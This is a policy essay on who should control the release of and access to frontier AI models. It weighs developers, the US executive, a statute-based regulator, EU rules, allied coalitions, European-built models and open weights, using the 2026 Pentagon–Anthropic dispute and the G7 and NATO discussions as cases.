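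The usual objection to company control is that nobody chose these companies to make such decisions. UN Today complained that Anthropic selected the users of Mythos with "No government mandate. No international oversight. No national accountability." A company could abuse this power by favouring large customers, or by releasing a model too early because a rival is about to release one. Developers can reply that they have their own checks, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. But the trust is not accountable to those Anthropic has left off its list, such as a German bank.

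Amodei worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and he does not defend company control as a lasting arrangement. He mentions the East India Company as a business that took on some of the powers of a state.

### The president decides on security grounds

The US executive has intelligence about foreign attackers that no company has. It can act within hours, as it did in June when it took two models offline. American voters can also remove the president. Trump made the political argument in February 2026, when he wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF".

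He was writing about Anthropic, whose dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence of how an administration treats a developer that refuses its demands.

#### The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept contracts that allowed "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance. The undisputed facts appear in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

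On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a risk under two procurement laws. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite results.

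In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, though she left the Pentagon free to buy from other companies. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no proper chance to respond, and had no reasonable basis for the designation. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other frontier model, and was mainly arguing that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin also pointed out that the two threats made in February contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

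The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one against Anthropic on 25 September under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

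The majority's practical concern was that a model might stop working mid-operation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) likewise argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. But he agreed with her that invoking "national security" should not end a court's review.

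Anthropic had a good answer about the version of Claude already in use. Its two restrictions were only contract terms, and it could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. Both points are true, but they apply equally to every other developer.

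Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought Congress had written the law to counter deliberate sabotage by deceptive means. The technology industry association CCIA sided with her, and its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the law, as the majority read it, a potentially coercive mechanism. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer pointed to a narrower remedy, arguing that the Pentagon could simply not buy a model that failed to meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

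On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

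#### Executive power over a developer

Neither procurement law lets the Pentagon stop a public release, and Claude remained on sale throughout. But the government is a large customer, and Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. A developer that depends on military contracts would have to consider the risk of similar losses before refusing an informal request to delay a model.

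Court review was slow. Hegseth designated Anthropic a week after the February meeting, and the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days of 6 March. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation pending its ruling, weighing harm to "a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict. It ruled three weeks after the removal deadline passed in early September.

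The dispute also gives reason to doubt that executive control would make releases more cautious. In February the administration wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions, and in June it wanted stronger ones. Both demands could be sincere, since a military user and an anonymous member of the public present different risks, but they show that the executive could use its control to loosen restrictions as well as tighten them.

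*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how the question of who may use frontier AI models is shifting from open politics to national security. American voters can't judge a president's choice of trusted partners if they never see the list, and voters in other countries have no say in it.

### A regulator decides under a statute

Amodei proposes a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A government agency, or independent private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, would have to test any model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of one of these risks, and there would be safeguards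 against political favouritism.

*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) calls this an important argument. The sponsors of the three federal proposals also want the government to be able to stop a model, so this answer has more support in Congress than the others.

On paper, control under a law passed by Congress is the most accountable option, at least to Americans. Congress sets the grounds for a decision, officials have to give reasons, and a company can appeal. But the supply-chain case shows how much depends on the drafting. The 2018 law defined risk and gave a right to go to court, yet a two-judge majority read one verb in a way that gave the Pentagon wide discretion. According to CCIA, the majority also thought that national security assessments called for more deference. A law on releases would therefore need to define the dangers tightly, as Amodei's list of four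 tries to do.

A tight definition can also miss serious risks. Amodei thinks that if Anthropic wrote a fixed list of requirements into its voluntary safety policy, it could easily spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turned out to matter very little, while the list left out some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its policy in a week, but Congress may take years to amend a statute. For this reason Amodei used to favour only disclosure laws, but he changed his mind because he thinks Mythos Preview made the cyber risk undeniable.

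The other weakness is delay. In the same essay, Amodei complains that drug regulators in the United States and Europe typically take seven to eight years to deal with a new medicine. An AI regulator could meet a deadline, but only if it had enough testers.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. The computing threshold partly addresses this concern, because a start-up with a small model would not have to pay for tests. But a new company trying to build its first frontier model would face the same tests as Anthropic with far less money and experience.

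### Each market's regulator decides for its territory

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission decides the conditions under which a model may stay on the European market. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen defends this system, and Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wants her to enforce it more strictly. In the United States, Jacobs and Maloy similarly argue that states should be free to go beyond federal rules.

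The case for public or allied control is that the people a model could harm should have a say through their own institutions. If an AI agent attacks a hospital in Lyon, the patients it harms can vote in European elections but not in Californian ones. A regulator that abuses its power would also do less damage than Washington could, because it can close only its own market, whereas Washington's order in June cut off everyone's access to the two models.

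The Commission can gain good technical knowledge of a model because it can demand the weights, but it has only a few dozen people to examine them. It also acts fairly slowly outside emergencies. A regulator could use safety as a pretext to protect local firms, but the AI Act makes this harder by entitling companies to reasons for a decision, a hearing and an appeal.

Amodei argues that rules on these risks would be more effective and less burdensome if countries coordinated them. Many developers already follow both a single European code and California's law, so the burden has been bearable so far.

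The more serious limit is that a market regulator's power to block a model does not let it secure access to one. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports mixed reactions among allied governments after Washington showed that it could cut off access instantly.

### Allied governments share the decision

G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France three days after the June order. According to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, several delegations talked with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick around the opening dinner about letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models. These partners might be countries or companies.

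Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* explains that France worried about allies losing access to frontier models just when they needed them to protect energy, water and health networks. The American argument for refusing access was that a powerful technology is safest when few have it. *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), from the conservative outlet Human Events, quotes a defence of that position: "It's America making sure the technology is protected." The two reports appeared within hours of each other and seem to conflict, but the administration could have refused access that week while discussing terms for later.

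At a closed lunch on 17 June, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Canada agreed, but the meeting produced nothing binding. NATO leaders met in Ankara three weeks later, and *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) predicted that the official programme would barely mention the subject.

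None of this would have given allies a vote on releases. A trusted partner can use a model once Washington has approved it. Under Amodei's plan, democracies would coordinate their safety tests and share chips, but each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the United States would still decide on the release of American models.

Haydn Belfield goes further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), proposing that allied governments and companies train frontier models together in a US-led partnership. Governments that had paid for a model together would have a strong claim to decide jointly on its release. By contrast, no prominent figure in the G7 discussions advocated giving allies a veto over models that American companies build with their own money.

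#### What allies could decide together

An alliance could begin with the countries that already have government testers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, brought together ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Canada. It works on the science of testing and has no authority over releases. The members could share three kinds of decision, some much more easily than others.

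Testing is the easiest task for allies to share, and American and British officials already tested models together in 2024. An alliance could divide the work, with one country testing for biological risks and another for cyber risks, and accept one another's results. The United States would gain skilled testers and give up very little.

Lists of trusted partners would be harder. Each ally could nominate the banks, hospitals and power companies it most wanted to protect, and the United States could object to a name on security grounds. This would have given ENISA a formal way to seek access to the model it spent the summer waiting for. But American officials were reportedly worried in June about a Mythos partner's links to China, so they would probably insist on checking every name. An ally would then be entitled to nominate organizations and hear the reasons for a refusal, but not to get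 access for them.

Emergency withdrawal is the hardest decision to share, because waiting for seven governments to vote would take too long if a model were helping attackers. A more practical rule would let the United States act alone at first, then require it to explain the order to its allies and let them review it after perhaps two weeks. In June, such a review would have started before Commerce lifted its order, and allied testers could have checked for themselves whether the jailbreak was as serious as officials feared.

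#### Why Washington would agree

The United States needs its allies' help to control access to chips. Amodei's coalition would share advanced chips and the equipment for making them while denying both to adversaries, which works only if allies apply the same controls. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands has something the United States wants. The Asset's *Access not ownership key to AI sovereignty outside US* adds that more resilient allies also strengthen America's position.

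These are good reasons to give allies access, but weaker reasons to let them share decisions. The United States has won cooperation on chip controls without offering anyone a vote on AI models, and in July Trump went to the NATO summit knowing that allies had to ask him for access. Joint testing and agreed procedures for nominating partners are therefore realistic, but a shared power of withdrawal probably isn't unless allies are willing to withhold something in return.

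An alliance would have more technical knowledge than most of its members have alone. It would answer to more of the people a model affects, though less directly, because no electorate could remove it. A member could abuse its position to win commercial favours. People in countries outside the alliance, such as India or Brazil, would be as exposed to a dangerous model as people in a member country such as Canada, but would have no part in the decision.

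#### The nuclear comparison

Belfield models two of his other proposed institutions on nuclear controls. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Countries without certification could not import advanced chips, an arrangement he compares to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The comparison with nuclear material works fairly well for chips, which are physical objects that few factories can make and inspectors can count. It fails for finished models because stealing a copy of a model's weights leaves the original in place, and an inspector can't establish how many other copies exist. Amodei thinks the models of 2026 resemble cars, aircraft and medicines, and that later ones may come to resemble nuclear material.

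### Building a model in Europe

If the United States won't let Europe share in its decisions, Europe might gain a say only by having its own models. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) proposes that mid-sized economies, which it calls "AI bridge powers", pool their computing power, energy, researchers and data to build such models. A few countries would start the project and share its costs, access and main decisions, and others could join later. Europe already has some of the arrangements this would need, such as free movement for researchers and the Horizon Europe research fund.

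*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests that such a group could catch up with richer rivals by sharing the expensive first stage of training and pursuing research directions that don't depend on matching American spending. It also identifies reliability as an opportunity, because industries such as banking want to be able to control and trust an AI tool before they use it widely.

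A European model would improve Europe's bargaining position, because a threat to cut off access is weaker if the customer can switch to something nearly as good. A government that owns part of a model can also decide which hospitals get it first. But a European model would still give Europe no say over when Anthropic or OpenAI releases a model.

The Asset argues instead that America's closest allies should first preserve their access to American models, since not every country needs to build its own. Preserving access is cheaper than building models and would work sooner, but it relies on goodwill that ran out in June.

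Timing matters as much as money. If a European model arrived a year after Mythos, attackers might already have had a similar model for months before European banks could use theirs to search their systems for vulnerabilities. The European model would be useful if Europe lost access to American models for a long time, but it would offer little protection against the newest threats. Its developer would probably also train it on American-designed chips, which Washington could restrict too.

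Europe can gain influence through its large market and ASML's machines as well as by building its own models. But it can use the market and the machines only to refuse or withhold things, and only a model of its own would directly replace what it lost in June. Europe can negotiate while it builds. The report on the NATO summit describes European allies demanding access to American models while developing their own AI for defence.

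### Downloadable models

All five answers depend on somebody being able to withhold the model. Once a developer anywhere publishes the weights of a model with similar abilities, excluded banks and criminals alike can run it on their own computers.

Access control therefore gives defenders time to repair their software, but only until an equally capable model can be downloaded. If such a model appears nine months after the original, they have at most nine months. The delay helps only if the repairs are made in that time, and open-source maintainers fell far behind with repairs in the spring of 2026. An organisation without access may benefit more from faster repairs to the software it shares with everyone else than from getting access itself.

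A short head start also favours decision-makers who can act quickly. If an alliance took six months to agree on its trusted partners, the restriction might no longer matter by the time the list was ready.

None of the five can do much about weights that a foreign developer has already published. An American regulator could stop an American company from publishing weights, which the White House's current framework reportedly doesn't attempt, but has no authority over a company in Beijing. Chip controls also reach foreign developers, because they affect who can train a frontier model. Amodei credits them with much of the American lead over China. But they only slow rivals, who can also save computing power by distilling a better model.

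Downloadable models also give Europeans an advantage that no treaty offers, because users keep the copies they have downloaded. A hospital in Milan that had downloaded a model in May could still use it on 13 June, regardless of what the US Commerce Secretary had written to its developer.
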